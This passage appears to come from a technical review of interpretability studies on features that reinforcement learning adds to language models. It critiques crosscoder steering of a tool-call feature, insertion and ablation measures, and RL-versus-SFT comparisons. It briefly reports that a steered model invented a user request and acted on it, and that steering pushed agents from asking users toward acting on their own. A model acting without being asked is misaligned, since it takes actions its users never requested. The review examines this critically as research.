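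Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained the RL model with GRPO. Their prompt lists the available tools and asks the model to write down its reasoning first, followed by a tool call, a reply to the user, or both. An output earned one point if it had the required parts in the right order. A second score, from −3 to 3, compared the model's calls with the correct ones:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3,$$

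where $R_{\max}$ counts the matches in tool names, parameter names and parameter values, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest count possible. Suppose the right answer is one call with two parameters. The tool's name is worth 1, the parameter names 1 and the two values 2, so $S_{\max}=4$. A call with one wrong value has three matches and scores 1.5, or 2.5 with the format point, while a perfect call scores 4 in total. Most of the reward was therefore for the content of the call, not its template.

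Shportko and colleagues compared this model with plain Qwen2.5-3B, which they treat as its base model. But Qian and colleagues list their 3-billion-parameter starting point as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. If the released RL model started there too, it differs from plain Qwen2.5-3B by both instruction tuning and RL, and either could have produced a feature that separates the two. That difference might also help explain why plain Qwen2.5-3B made no correct calls in the study. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 51.59% on API-Bank, a test of tool use, before RL and 67.00% after, according to the ToolRL project page, Lifelong Agents.

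All 48 dictionaries describe layer 13. Twelve are ordinary crosscoders, and the other 36 are partitioned crosscoders that reserve 3%, 5% or 10% of their features for each model. The best single-feature result came from one of the smaller partitioned dictionaries, which reserves 10% of its features for each model and has 45 features active at a time.

### The effect of one feature and of many

To decide which features to steer, Shportko and colleagues ranked them by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

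$$d_j = \frac{\bar f_j^{\,\text{tool}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{general}}}{s_j}.$$

The numerator is the feature's average strength on tool-use text minus its average on general text, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation within the two groups. A feature that averages 2.0 on tool-use text and 0.2 on general text, with a standard deviation of 0.5, scores 3.6.

They then multiplied the strengths of the top-ranked features by a factor $\alpha$ of up to 64 while the RL model ran. They tested each combination of feature count and $\alpha$ on 40 prompts, so each prompt is worth 2.5 percentage points. The table gives the gain in correct tool calls at the best $\alpha$ for each number of features.

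| Features steered | Exclusive to the RL model | Shared, same dictionary type | Ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +65.0 | +32.5 | +47.5 |
| 2 | +65.0 | +17.5 | +57.5 |
| 3 | +62.5 | +40.0 | +30.0 |
| 5 | +47.5 | +47.5 | +57.5 |
| 7 | +47.5 | +27.5 | not tested |
| 9 | not tested | +45.0 | +47.5 |
| 33 | not tested | not tested | +70.0 |
| 38 | not tested | +62.5 | not tested |

One exclusive feature did as well as any larger set of exclusive features. The ordinary crosscoder did best with 33 features, where it beat the single exclusive feature by 5 points, or two prompts out of 40. Shportko and colleagues conclude that partitioning concentrates the ability to call tools into a minimal set of features. They don't claim that it makes steering stronger overall, and with no limit on the number of features, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of dictionary ($p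 = 0.51$).

The results are less orderly than that conclusion suggests. In the ordinary crosscoder, the gain falls from 57.5 points with two features to 30 with three, then returns to 57.5 with five. There are no results between 9 and 33 features, so we can't tell whether 15 would have done as well as 33. Steering all seven exclusive features on the list gives 47.5 points, not 65.

Adding features again made steering less effective when Shportko and colleagues combined exclusive and shared features, and the best combination gained only 35 points. If each feature carried a share of the behaviour, adding more should have helped, or at least done no harm. The researchers suspect that the directions partly cancel. For example, suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), both at strength 1. With $\alpha = 32$, steering the first alone adds 31 units along its direction. Steering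 both adds (31, 0) + (−18.6, 24.8) = (12.4, 24.8), which leaves only 12.4 units along the first direction. The curve therefore depends on how the directions overlap and how strongly the researchers steer, so it is weak evidence about how many features the RL model itself uses. Steering one feature strongly may also leave little room for improvement, so a second feature could matter a good deal in the unsteered model and still add nothing here.

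The number of features needed also varied with the dictionary. In the partitioned dictionary with 45 active features per token, steering a few features with a large $\alpha$ worked best. In one that allowed 160 active features and left its exclusive features unpenalised, steering more features with a moderate $\alpha$ worked best. The model and the behaviour were the same in both cases, so the count of one feature partly depends on the dictionary.

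The result at layer 13 also held at most of the other layers tested. Shportko and colleagues repeated the test across nine of the model's 36 layers, and in seven of them steering a single exclusive feature gained at least 35 points. Layers 18 and 24 had no exclusive feature that favoured tool text, so there was nothing to steer. The average gain over all nine layers was 43.3 points, which works out at about 56 for the seven that had a feature to steer. These seven results are not independent confirmations, because what an early layer writes into the residual stream usually remains readable in later layers, so several dictionaries may have found the same signal. If they found different ones, the behaviour involves at least seven features, one per layer.

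### Where the 65 points start

The meaning of the 65-point gain depends on whether it starts from the original RL model or from the model running on the dictionary's reconstructions. The original model scored 19% on 100 held-out prompts, and this dictionary's reconstruction alone raised that to 57%. The gain can't start from the reconstructed model, because adding 65 points to 57% would give 122%. Yet Shportko and colleagues label the reconstructed model as the "before" case in the one prompt they use to illustrate the effect of steering.

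The confidence interval for the single feature, 47.9 to 82.1 points, narrows down the starting rate further. If each of the 40 prompts is scored as right or wrong, that interval is possible only if 27 prompts went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. So at least 27 prompts were wrong before steering, and the starting rate was at most 32.5%. The same calculation for the 33-feature result gives 29 prompts that became right and one that became wrong, for a starting rate of at most 27.5%. The reconstructions from the twelve ordinary crosscoders all scored at least 35%, which is too high for either result, but the original model's 19% fits both. Starting from 19%, the steered model would score about 84% with one feature and 89% with 33.

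Shportko and colleagues ran a control that helps answer the remaining question of whether the steered runs also went through the reconstruction. They steered features that are reserved for the base model and by design can't write to the RL model, and the change was exactly zero at every setting. If they had run the steered model on reconstructions and compared it with the original, those settings would have shown the gain from reconstruction, around 38 points. The most consistent reading is that they added the steering term to the original activations, as in their formula, and compared the result with the unsteered original. In that case, steering accounts for all 65 points. This reading conflicts with their caption, in which both the steered and unsteered runs pass through the dictionary. The caption could be right only if reconstruction did far worse on these 40 prompts than on the 100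 in the main comparison, and the probability of such a large gap arising by chance is well under 1%. Publishing the unsteered score for the 40 prompts would settle the question.

The 19% is suspiciously low for a model that scores 67% on API-Bank. The two tests differ, but the study's limit of 200 tokens per output may also explain part of the gap. Qian and colleagues trained the model to reason before it calls a tool, so it could use up the 200 tokens before finishing the call. In that case, anything that made the model reason less or start its call sooner would raise the score without improving its use of tools. However, the one failure printed in full ended well short of the limit, after about 50 words in which the model asked the user for more information. Rerunning the unsteered model with a limit of, say, 1,000 tokens would show how many of its failures were unfinished calls.

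Reconstruction with one of the 48 dictionaries, which allowed 160 active features, took the RL model from 19% to 83% without steering. That 64-point gain is practically the same as the best single-feature result, although reconstruction doesn't single out any feature. Reconstruction with another dictionary added only 7 points. The unsteered RL model seems to be close to a threshold, and several different disturbances can push it over.

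### What the feature responds to

The feature behind the 65 points is number 136, which Shportko and colleagues describe as a detector of the tool-call template. It fires on formatting markers, such as the tags around a call or a reply, and on standard parameter text. Since steering multiplies a feature's existing strength, it acts only where the feature is already active. The training prompt spells out the template, including its markers, so steering may work by amplifying the instruction to use that template.

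Their printed example supports this but also raises doubts about what the score measures. They describe a prompt that lists seven list and string utilities and sets out the output format, but they mention no user request. The unsteered model replied that the request was unclear and asked for details, which the scorer marked as a failure on both format and tool use. With feature 136 amplified, the model invented a user message asking to split a list of five numbers into chunks of two, then called the right utility for that task. The scorer marked this as a success on both counts.

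In a deployed agent, the first answer would be much better. Qian and colleagues' template also allows a reply without a tool call, so asking for clarification did not break the rules the model had learned. We can't tell from one example how many of the 27 repaired prompts were like this, but if the others also lacked a request, much of the gain could be a greater readiness to act without being asked. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found a similar shift in a larger Qwen model. He tried to steer five separate traits of AI agents, but the steering mostly moved the model along a single axis of agency, from asking the user to acting on its own.

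The results for the 48 reconstructions also suggest that whether the model makes a call matters more than what the call contains. In all 48, the share of the RL model's outputs with the correct format was within two points of the share with a correct tool call, so outputs that followed the template apparently almost always passed the tool check too. Feature 136 could therefore produce almost the entire measured gain by triggering the template, while the model's existing mechanisms chose the tool and filled in the arguments.

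Some of the feature labels are also unreliable. Shportko and colleagues had a language model describe what each exclusive feature responds to, then tested whether the description could separate the feature's top examples from random text. They called a feature interpretable if its description reached 80% accuracy. Of the ten leading features they list from one dictionary, four meet that threshold and two score 50%, no better than guessing. The strongest of the ten separates tool text from general text almost perfectly. Its description refers to a language model instructed to use tools, which is also a fair summary of the prompts.

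### Whether the feature belongs to RL's change

Ranking features by comparing their responses to tool text and general text finds those that respond to the subject of tool use, whether or not RL changed them. A feature that behaved identically in both models would get the same $d$ as one that RL had created, if both responded to the text in the same way. The method compares the models only through the partition, which the researchers impose before training. Running the same tool prompts through both models and ranking features by the difference in their activity would have been closer to the question.

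Steering the RL model has a similar drawback. Amplifying feature 136 makes the model call tools more often, but it already calls them some of the time. This test can't replace adding the feature to the base model or ablating it in the RL model. Shportko and colleagues suggest that setting features to zero could suppress unwanted behaviour, but they report no such test for feature 136. They nevertheless write in the abstract published with a machine learning workshop that the features "causally mediate" tool calling. Another version of the abstract omits "causally", which is closer to the evidence.

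Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, did run a removal test, on a Qwen3-4B model trained with RL on mathematics. On 100 prompts, ablating the features that looked specific to the RL model did not harm performance on the task detectably more than a random intervention of the same size. Mathematics is a different kind of behaviour from tool use, and a fixed template may well be easier to tie to one feature, but the tool-use study has no such control for either removing or amplifying its feature. Steering features reserved for the base model is no substitute, because it adds nothing to the RL model. A fair control would add a random vector of the same length as the feature 136 term, or amplify an equally strong feature unrelated to tools. Such a control might well gain a fair number of points, given how much reconstruction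 alone can do.

On these prompts, steering a single dictionary feature reliably turned a model that seldom made an acceptable tool call into one that usually did. Shportko and colleagues picked the best setting from a grid and did not run it again, which probably exaggerates the size of the effect. But steering repaired 27 prompts and spoiled only one, a result far too lopsided to be luck, even across hundreds of settings. When only a few features were steered, exclusive features also worked modestly better than shared ones ($p = 0.019$). These results establish that steering one feature can substantially change the behaviour in this model. They do not settle whether RL put the behaviour there, or in how many features. Shportko and colleagues do not claim that the base model wholly lacked the ability. They also warn that twelve ordinary crosscoders and 36 partitioned ones are too few for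 a firm comparison between the two designs.

### Capability spillover

The base model improved slightly from reconstruction alone, which Shportko and colleagues call capability spillover. This is the result that fits least well with a single-feature explanation. The gain averaged 6.8 points, but ranged from zero with two of the dictionaries to 20 points with one. None of the base model's outputs had the correct overall format under any dictionary, so it did not acquire the full behaviour of the RL model.

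The dictionary containing feature 136 had the largest spillover. Features reserved for the RL model can't write to the base model, so those 20 points must have come through the rest of the dictionary, most likely the shared features. Partitioning reduced the spillover but didn't stop it. The base model reached about 9% on average with the ordinary crosscoders and 6% with the partitioned ones. Shportko and colleagues accept that this partly refutes the idea behind the partition, which was to contain everything specific to one model. They describe the result as a filter, not a sink. Passing activations through the dictionary cleans up the signal for tool calls, but the reserved features don't capture all of the ability. Penalising the activity of those features also made the RL model's reconstructions slightly worse at calling tools. They averaged about 48% correct, compared with 52% without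 the penalty.

Some of the spillover may have a more mundane source in how the dictionaries work. The Hugging Face model card for one of them, *cc-D8k-nol1-k45*, confirms that the encoder adds up both models' contributions. If the spillover test ran the encoder in the same way, the RL model was processing the same text alongside the base model, and its activity helped set the feature strengths from which the dictionary rebuilt the base model's activations. The base model would then have been receiving information from the RL model during the test. Shportko and colleagues attribute the effect to the shared features, and worry that publishing a crosscoder could give a weaker model abilities that its developers had left out. There would be much less reason to worry if the RL model had to be running as well. Repeating the test with the RL model's input to the encoder set to zero would distinguish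 between the two explanations.

The same card also supports the suspicion that the training text itself tilts reconstructions towards tool use. It describes training on only the last token of each sample, with a smaller collection repeated to fill the tool-use half. A dictionary trained this way has to reconstruct every other position using features learned from last tokens, so it may shift the reconstruction of any token towards the model's state at the end of a tool-use sample. The size of that shift could vary between dictionaries even if none of them had isolated what RL changed.

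## Carrying the behaviour: insertion, removal and completeness

Amplifying feature 136 in the RL model did not show whether the feature carries what RL changed. Adding features to the base model and ablating them in the RL model could show this, but the results of both tests need to be measured on a common scale.

### Three measures

Let $m$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the share of problems solved. $B$ is the base model, $R$ the RL model and $S$ the feature set. $B{+}S$ is the base model with the set added, and $R{-}S$ is the RL model with the set ablated. The share recovered by insertion and the share lost by removal are

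$$\mathrm{Ins}(S)=\frac{m(B{+}S)-m(B)}{m(R)-m(B)},\qquad \mathrm{Rem}(S)=\frac{m(R)-m(R{-}S)}{m(R)-m(B)}.$$

Suppose the base model solves 20% of the problems and the RL model solves 60%, a gain of 40 points. If adding the features to the base model raises its score to 50%, they recover 30 of those points, or 75% of the gain. If ablating them from the RL model lowers its score to 45%, that removes 15 points, or 37.5% of the gain.

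Completeness means that nothing of the behaviour is left once the set is gone. The term comes from research on circuits, the groups of components that perform a task inside a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures the performance that survives when the circuit is ablated, on a scale from 0 (everything ablated) to 1 (the intact model), so a perfect circuit scores 0. For a change made by training, the natural zero is the base model:

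$$\mathrm{Left}(S)=\frac{m(R{-}S)-m(B)}{m(R)-m(B)}=1-\mathrm{Rem}(S).$$

In the example, 62.5% of the change is left. On a single score, a set of features is complete if ablating it removes the whole change, but most behaviours need more than one score. If RL taught a model both to wrap its answers in tags and to calculate better, ablating the tag features could remove the whole gain on a test that requires tags and leave the better arithmetic untouched. Ablating a complete set would also remove the gain on an arithmetic test that doesn't require tags.

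Some papers report recovery as a share of the tuned model's performance instead of its gain over the base model, which makes the result look better. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model along 16 directions and recovered 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Part of that performance was already present, since the base model scored 36.3% on its own. The insertion still clearly worked, because copying a low-dimensional difference between the two models raised accuracy to 73.0%. Copying a set of interpretable coordinates raised it only to 37.3%, which suggests that coordinates that make sense to a person may carry almost none of what training added.

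The result of an insertion also depends on which model's later layers process the inserted activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes cross-model patching, which runs both models on the same input and inserts the tuned model's activations into the base model's run. Minder and colleagues instead fed their altered activations into the chat model's later layers, so their test could succeed even if the base model's later layers couldn't use the features.

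### Why a set can pass one test and fail another

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why inserting and removing a feature can give different results. Suppose a behaviour appears if either feature 1 or feature 2 is active, and RL switched on both. Adding feature 1 to the base model produces the full behaviour, but ablating it in the RL model has no effect because feature 2 is still active. If the behaviour needs both features, ablating feature 1 eliminates it, even though adding feature 1 alone to the base model has no effect.

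The two interventions also measure different quantities, as Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a simplified network whose components add up to a decision. Replacing a component's activity with its value from another run changes the output by the difference between the two values, while ablating it changes the output by its whole current value, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. In one of the paper's examples, two components each contribute −½ on one input and 1 on another, and the sign of their total decides the answer. The total for the first input is −1. Replacing one component's value with its value from the second input raises the total to ½ and flips the answer, but ablating one raises it only to −½ and leaves the answer unchanged.

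Khemais compares two inputs to one network, but the same arithmetic applies to one input in two models. Suppose a feature has strength 5 in the base model and 6 in the RL model, and the score equals the strength. Raising the base model's feature to 6 recovers 100% of RL's change. Ablating the feature in the RL model lowers the score by 6 points, but RL added only 1, so the share lost is 600%. A share above 100% means the ablated model scores below the base model, and the ablation has removed something that was there before RL.

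Redundant copies do occur in language models. In two small chat models, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) found three nearly orthogonal features that could each substitute for the others. Suppressing one at a time left unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three reduced the answers to placeholder text. Single-feature tests would therefore have missed the features' importance, while the joint test damaged far more than one behaviour. A model can also re-derive at one token what a researcher has removed at another, which is partly why *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind chatbot personas, avoids ablation.

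When a component is removed, other components often offset part of the loss, even if none is an exact copy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a component that contributes 10 units would appear to contribute only 3 when ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect across ordinary training text, though it was noisy and varied between components.

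Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components oppose the signal all the time, and that weakening the signal weakens their opposition, rather than switching on anything to repair the damage. They tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models, turning the main signal down by degrees. For 68 of 81 later components, the contribution had a significant, roughly linear relation to the signal's strength. One neuron in a Qwen model opposed the correct verdict when the model was intact and supported it when the signal was strongly reversed. On this account, setting a component to zero and setting it to its average change the signal by different amounts, so the share of a behaviour lost by removing a feature means little unless the researcher also states what replaced the feature.

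Ablation can also overstate a feature's role. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which one direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations. A dictionary may reconstruct that direction by adding several features whose components in other directions cancel. For instance, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) add up to (2, 0), so ablating the second leaves (1, 0.5), with a stray 0.5 that was in neither the model's activations nor the full reconstruction. In four models, removing only the part of each important feature that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature, so the damage seems to come largely from broken cancellation.

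Insertion can go wrong by pushing the activations into a region they never reach naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The later layers may then produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model never normally uses. Grant and colleagues measured such shifts for several common methods, including SAE reconstruction. They are particularly concerned about experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, and the best tool-call result used a factor of 32.

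### Format features in a model trained on mathematics

Du and colleagues provide the fullest insertion test of features that RL changed. They use thirteen checkpoints from 600 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The largest drift at layer 27, at the end of the 28-layer model, was more than four times the largest at layers 6 and 13. About ten features at layer 27 changed substantially. Those that grew mostly fire on paragraph breaks, newlines, markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps, while some of those that shrank fire on wordy connecting phrases. About 86% of the total growth came before step 50.

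Three scores separate format from arithmetic. Strict accuracy requires the right number inside the prescribed wrapper, as the reward did. Lenient accuracy counts the right number wherever it appears. The tag rate is the share of answers with a valid wrapper, right or wrong. Strict accuracy is within 0.025 of lenient accuracy times the tag rate.

Du and colleagues then took the features that had grown and added their directions to the base model's activations, at four strengths. The last column shows the result of applying the insertion formula to strict accuracy.

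| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate | Share of strict gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 | 0% |
| Base, steered at 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 | 20% |
| Base, steered at 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 113% |
| Base, steered at 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 | 53% |
| Base, steered at 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 | −40% |
| RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 | 100% |

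At strength 10, the best of the four tested, the steered base model slightly outscored the RL model. The published confidence intervals are consistent with a sample of 120 problems, which would mean 6 strict successes for the base model, 21 for the RL model and 23 for the steered model, a lead of two problems.

The abstract says that steering recovers "around 80%" of RL's performance gain, but no steering strength in the table gives that figure. The steered model's 17 extra successes are 81% of the RL model's total of 21, so the 80% may be a share of RL's score instead of its gain, or it may come from a different evaluation. The discrepancy matters little with so few problems. Recovering 80% of the gain would have meant 18 successes, or 15%, which is within the steered model's confidence interval of 13.1% to 27.1%. The safe conclusion is that steering recovered most of RL's strict gain, and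 possibly all of it.

Most of what steering recovered was formatting. If lenient accuracy had stayed at the base model's 0.275 while the tag rate rose to 0.600, their product would have been 0.165, not far below the steered model's actual 0.192. RL's own gain was also mostly formatting. By the lenient measure, the RL model solved only about four more problems than the base model, which could easily be chance. Chat training seems to rely on formatting tokens in a similar way. When Minder and colleagues copied the chat model's activations at only the tokens that mark conversation turns, they closed at least as much of the gap as they had with the more exclusive half of their features.

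The results form an inverted U as steering strength increases. At strength 5, the tags appear more often but still in under a third of answers, and at 15 both the tag rate and lenient accuracy have dropped from their peak. At 20, the model gets only one answer in 120 right by the lenient measure, so the steering has broken the arithmetic as well as the format. Du and colleagues attribute this to pushing the activations too far from their natural range. In an earlier version of their analysis, they used strengths that were too high and only lenient scoring, and wrongly concluded that steering did not work. An insertion result from a single strength could have been anything from 113% to −40%. A peak shows only that some amount of these features can produce the format. Adding each feature's measured change, at the tokens where it occurs, is an easier way to test whether RL uses that amount.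 In the image generators, the average change made by RL did much worse than fitted vectors.

This test is also easy to pass because the steering is applied so late in the model. After layer 27, at most one layer remains before the model computes its next-token probabilities, so adding a direction there is close to raising the probability of certain tokens directly. An answer tag is well suited to this because it uses the same few tokens for every problem.

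The matching removal test would ablate the drifting features in the RL model and count the tags. Du and colleagues ablated seven format features and found that accuracy changed by at most 0.008. This result doesn't replace the removal test, because the seven features include none of the four that the paper highlights as growing in every run, and the scoring ignored format. The format features pass the insertion test, but their removal share, and therefore their completeness, is still unknown.

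### Arithmetic features that RL may not have added

Du and colleagues also assembled a set of features for arithmetic, which gave opposite results. Each feature had to be strongly active in the base model's rare correct answers, distinguish hard mathematical prompts from trivial ones, become stronger across four sets of mathematics problems, and be prominent late in the answer. The drift measurements at the end of the prompt could easily have missed such features.

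Ablating this set lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, by 0.34 to 0.37 in models trained with four different RL algorithms. RL had raised accuracy by about 0.34 in the comparison, so ablation removed all of that gain or slightly more. The set looks complete only when judged by removal. When Du and colleagues held the same features at a fixed strength in the base model, accuracy rose by only 0.06 at the best setting, which is 18% of RL's gain. Adding the directions evenly to every token did not reproduce RL's effect either.

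The damage was specific to arithmetic. The ablated model still wrote what looked like structured reasoning, but with corrupted numbers and intermediate results. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.02, and its scores on two tests of non-arithmetic reasoning hardly changed. Ablating random sets of the same number of features had almost no effect, but this is a fairly weak control. Only 32 of the 12,288 features are active on each token, so the average feature is active on one token in 384, and a few random features would be inactive on almost every token. A fairer comparison would use random features that are active as often as the ablated ones.

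Du and colleagues interpret the results as showing that arithmetic depends on a state the model must maintain while it writes. The features stay active throughout the answer in the RL model but fade in the base model. On this interpretation, holding them at a constant level would fail because they need to rise and fall with the calculation. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) offers some evidence that timing matters. It steered base models with a vector for the kind of reasoning step needed at each point, and a small trained network set the strength. This recovered about 77% of the accuracy gap to the RL model in pairs with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Steering at random positions instead cut the recovery to −8% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger. However, the trained network makes this intervention more powerful than adding features, and the RL model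 may not work the same way.

The fading could also be an effect of the base model's mistakes. Once a calculation goes wrong, the text that follows contains less sound arithmetic, so features that respond to sound arithmetic would weaken. Running both models on the same correct solution would separate the two explanations. If the features still faded in the base model, its own mistakes could not be the reason. The features also have at most one layer after them, which leaves little room for further calculation on the same token and suggests that they are mainly a readout of earlier work. Ablating them would spoil the result, but setting them by hand would not supply the calculation that normally produces it.

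A larger gap in the evidence concerns RL itself. The ablation shows that the RL model needs these features for arithmetic, but the base model may need them just as much. This is more than a formal possibility, because the first criterion selected features that were already strongly active when the base model got an answer right. The missing control is to ablate the same set in the base model and compare the two losses:

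$$D(S)=\big[m(R)-m(R{-}S)\big]-\big[m(B)-m(B{-}S)\big].$$

Suppose, in round figures, that the base model scores 0.40, the RL model scores 0.75, and ablation lowers the RL model's score by 0.35. If ablation also lowers the base model's score from 0.40 to 0.05, $D$ is zero. Both models then rely on the set equally, and the ablation doesn't show where RL's gain comes from. If the base model stays at 0.40, $D$ is 0.35, and the entire gain depends on the set. The removal share is 100% in both cases. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for later layers, by putting the same tuned later layers after the base model's earlier layers and after the tuned model's, then comparing the effects.

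Based on some published results, the ablation may remove more than RL added. In another evaluation, the same ablation lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, a loss of 0.116. Across five RL runs, the lenient gain on GSM8K ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. The loss is larger than all of these gains, but the samples are too small for the margin over the largest to be reliable. If the difference is real, at least part of the loss must be in arithmetic that the base model could already do.

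### The half of the activations outside the dictionary

The SAE in this study leaves about 52% of the variance unexplained, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the behaviour it misses. Inserting the format features into the base model, without any of the unexplained part, recovered about all of RL's strict gain.

The overall fraction can also hide how poorly a dictionary captures most of the content. Delisle and Tan split it into the error along the dominant direction and the error everywhere else. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

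$$\text{unexplained fraction of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{total unexplained fraction}}{1-w}.$$

Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Du and colleagues' SAE left a fraction of 0.52 of the total variance unexplained. If a dominant direction held 40% of that total and the SAE reconstructed it fully, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance would be about 0.87. However, Du and colleagues rescaled the activations before training, and Delisle and Tan found that normalising activations substantially reduced the dominant direction's effect in some published dictionaries, so the true fraction may be much closer to 0.52.

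Completeness depends on how much of RL's change lies in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the features do not explain. Subtracting a feature's contribution from the original activations leaves this error in place. If the score then falls to the base model's level, the error cannot sustain the behaviour by itself, though it may still be necessary. If some of the gain survives, it could come from other features or from the error, and ablating more features cannot rule out the error. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) treats reconstruction errors as components of the circuit and reports how well the circuit performs with and without them. The equivalent test here would be to add the RL model's error to the base model's reconstruction, as Minder and colleagues did with chat models. It would be most informative for arithmetic, where inserting the features left about 0.28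 of the 0.34 gain unaccounted for.

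## Induced by RL: new, strengthened or merely elicited

The RL model depends on its arithmetic features, but the base model may have depended on them just as much. Saying that RL "induced" a feature can mean that RL created a feature the base model lacked, made the model use an existing feature more strongly, or made an existing feature fire at better moments.

Suppose a feature makes the model check its work, and the model writes a four-step solution with an error in the third step. If RL created the feature, its activations on the four steps might go from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2, 0). If RL strengthened it, they might go from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 3, 0). If RL only improved its timing, they might go from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2, 0). In this last case, the average activation stays at 0.5, so a score based on that average would not change, even though the model now checks the right step.

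Four comparisons help to separate these cases.

| Comparison with the RL model | Result that would weaken the case for a feature created by RL |
|---|---|
| Base model reading the same text | The feature fires there too |
| SFT model trained from the same base on the same problems | SFT produces the same feature |
| Base model with worked examples in its prompt | The examples switch the feature on |
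| Model trained with a random reward | The feature grows just as much |

To compare features before and after RL, researchers have to run both models on the same text, because the models write different answers. A feature for checking work will fire more often in a model that writes more checks, even if RL didn't change how the feature responds to any given sentence.

### RL and SFT from the same starting point

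Shi, Han and colleagues made the most direct comparison of RL with SFT. They used each method to train Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL models learned only from whether their final answers were right. The SFT models imitated full solutions with correct final answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

RL did better than SFT outside mathematics. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller base model scored 78.5%, its SFT version 51.8% and its RL version 89.5%. In the crosscoders, most features were about equally strong in the base and tuned models after either kind of training. After SFT, however, a substantial number scored above 0.8 on the normalised relative norm, where 1 means exclusive to the tuned model, and some came close to 1. After RL, very few came near either end of the scale. The three-model crosscoder and a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct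 showed the same pattern.

This fits the view that RL mostly reuses what is already there, but the RL and SFT runs differed in more than the use of a reward. The SFT learning rate was fifty times the RL rate, and larger steps would probably change more features whatever the training signal. The SFT models also learned from another model's writing, while the RL models learned from their own. Training an SFT model on the RL model's correct answers, at a matched learning rate, would show how much of the contrast comes from RL itself. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive to one model.

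### Testing only the questions that changed

Shi, Han and colleagues then looked for features that explain RL's success outside mathematics. On each of five multiple-choice tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and compared the two models' feature strengths at the last token of the prompt. They kept only the features that rose, on all five tests, by at least a fifth of the largest rise. This left 50 features for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

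They set these features to zero in the RL model and to a fixed strength of 3.0 in the base model. The table shows the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points. They did not use the last two tests to choose the features.

| Test | 4B: zeroed in RL model | 4B: amplified in base model | 7B: zeroed in RL model | 7B: amplified in base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
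| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

The choice of questions guarantees the direction of these results. Before any intervention, the base model gets every selected question wrong and the RL model gets every one right, so changing their answers can only raise the base model's score and lower the RL model's. On a four-option question, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks at random among the other three will be right 33% of the time. Most of the gains on four-option tests are close to that figure or below it.

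The problem is clearest on PIQA, where each question has only two options, so a base model that changes a wrong answer always lands on the right one. The gains of 28.2 and 32.9 points therefore mean only that the models switched answers on about three questions in ten.

A few gains exceed what random re-guessing would produce, notably the 55.6 points on SciQ. But the base model probably also gave the right and wrong options similar scores on the selected questions. If it scored the wrong option 0.41 and the right one 0.39, a small push in almost any direction could swap them. Amplifying random features to the same strength would show how often that happens, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports such a control.

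Scores on the full tests would also help, because they would include questions that the model answers correctly before amplification but incorrectly after it. The 7-billion-parameter base model already answered 86.9% of SciQ correctly. If the selected questions made up 4% of the test, fixing 55.6% of them would add 2.2 percentage points, but the model would lose that gain if one in forty of its previously correct answers became wrong.

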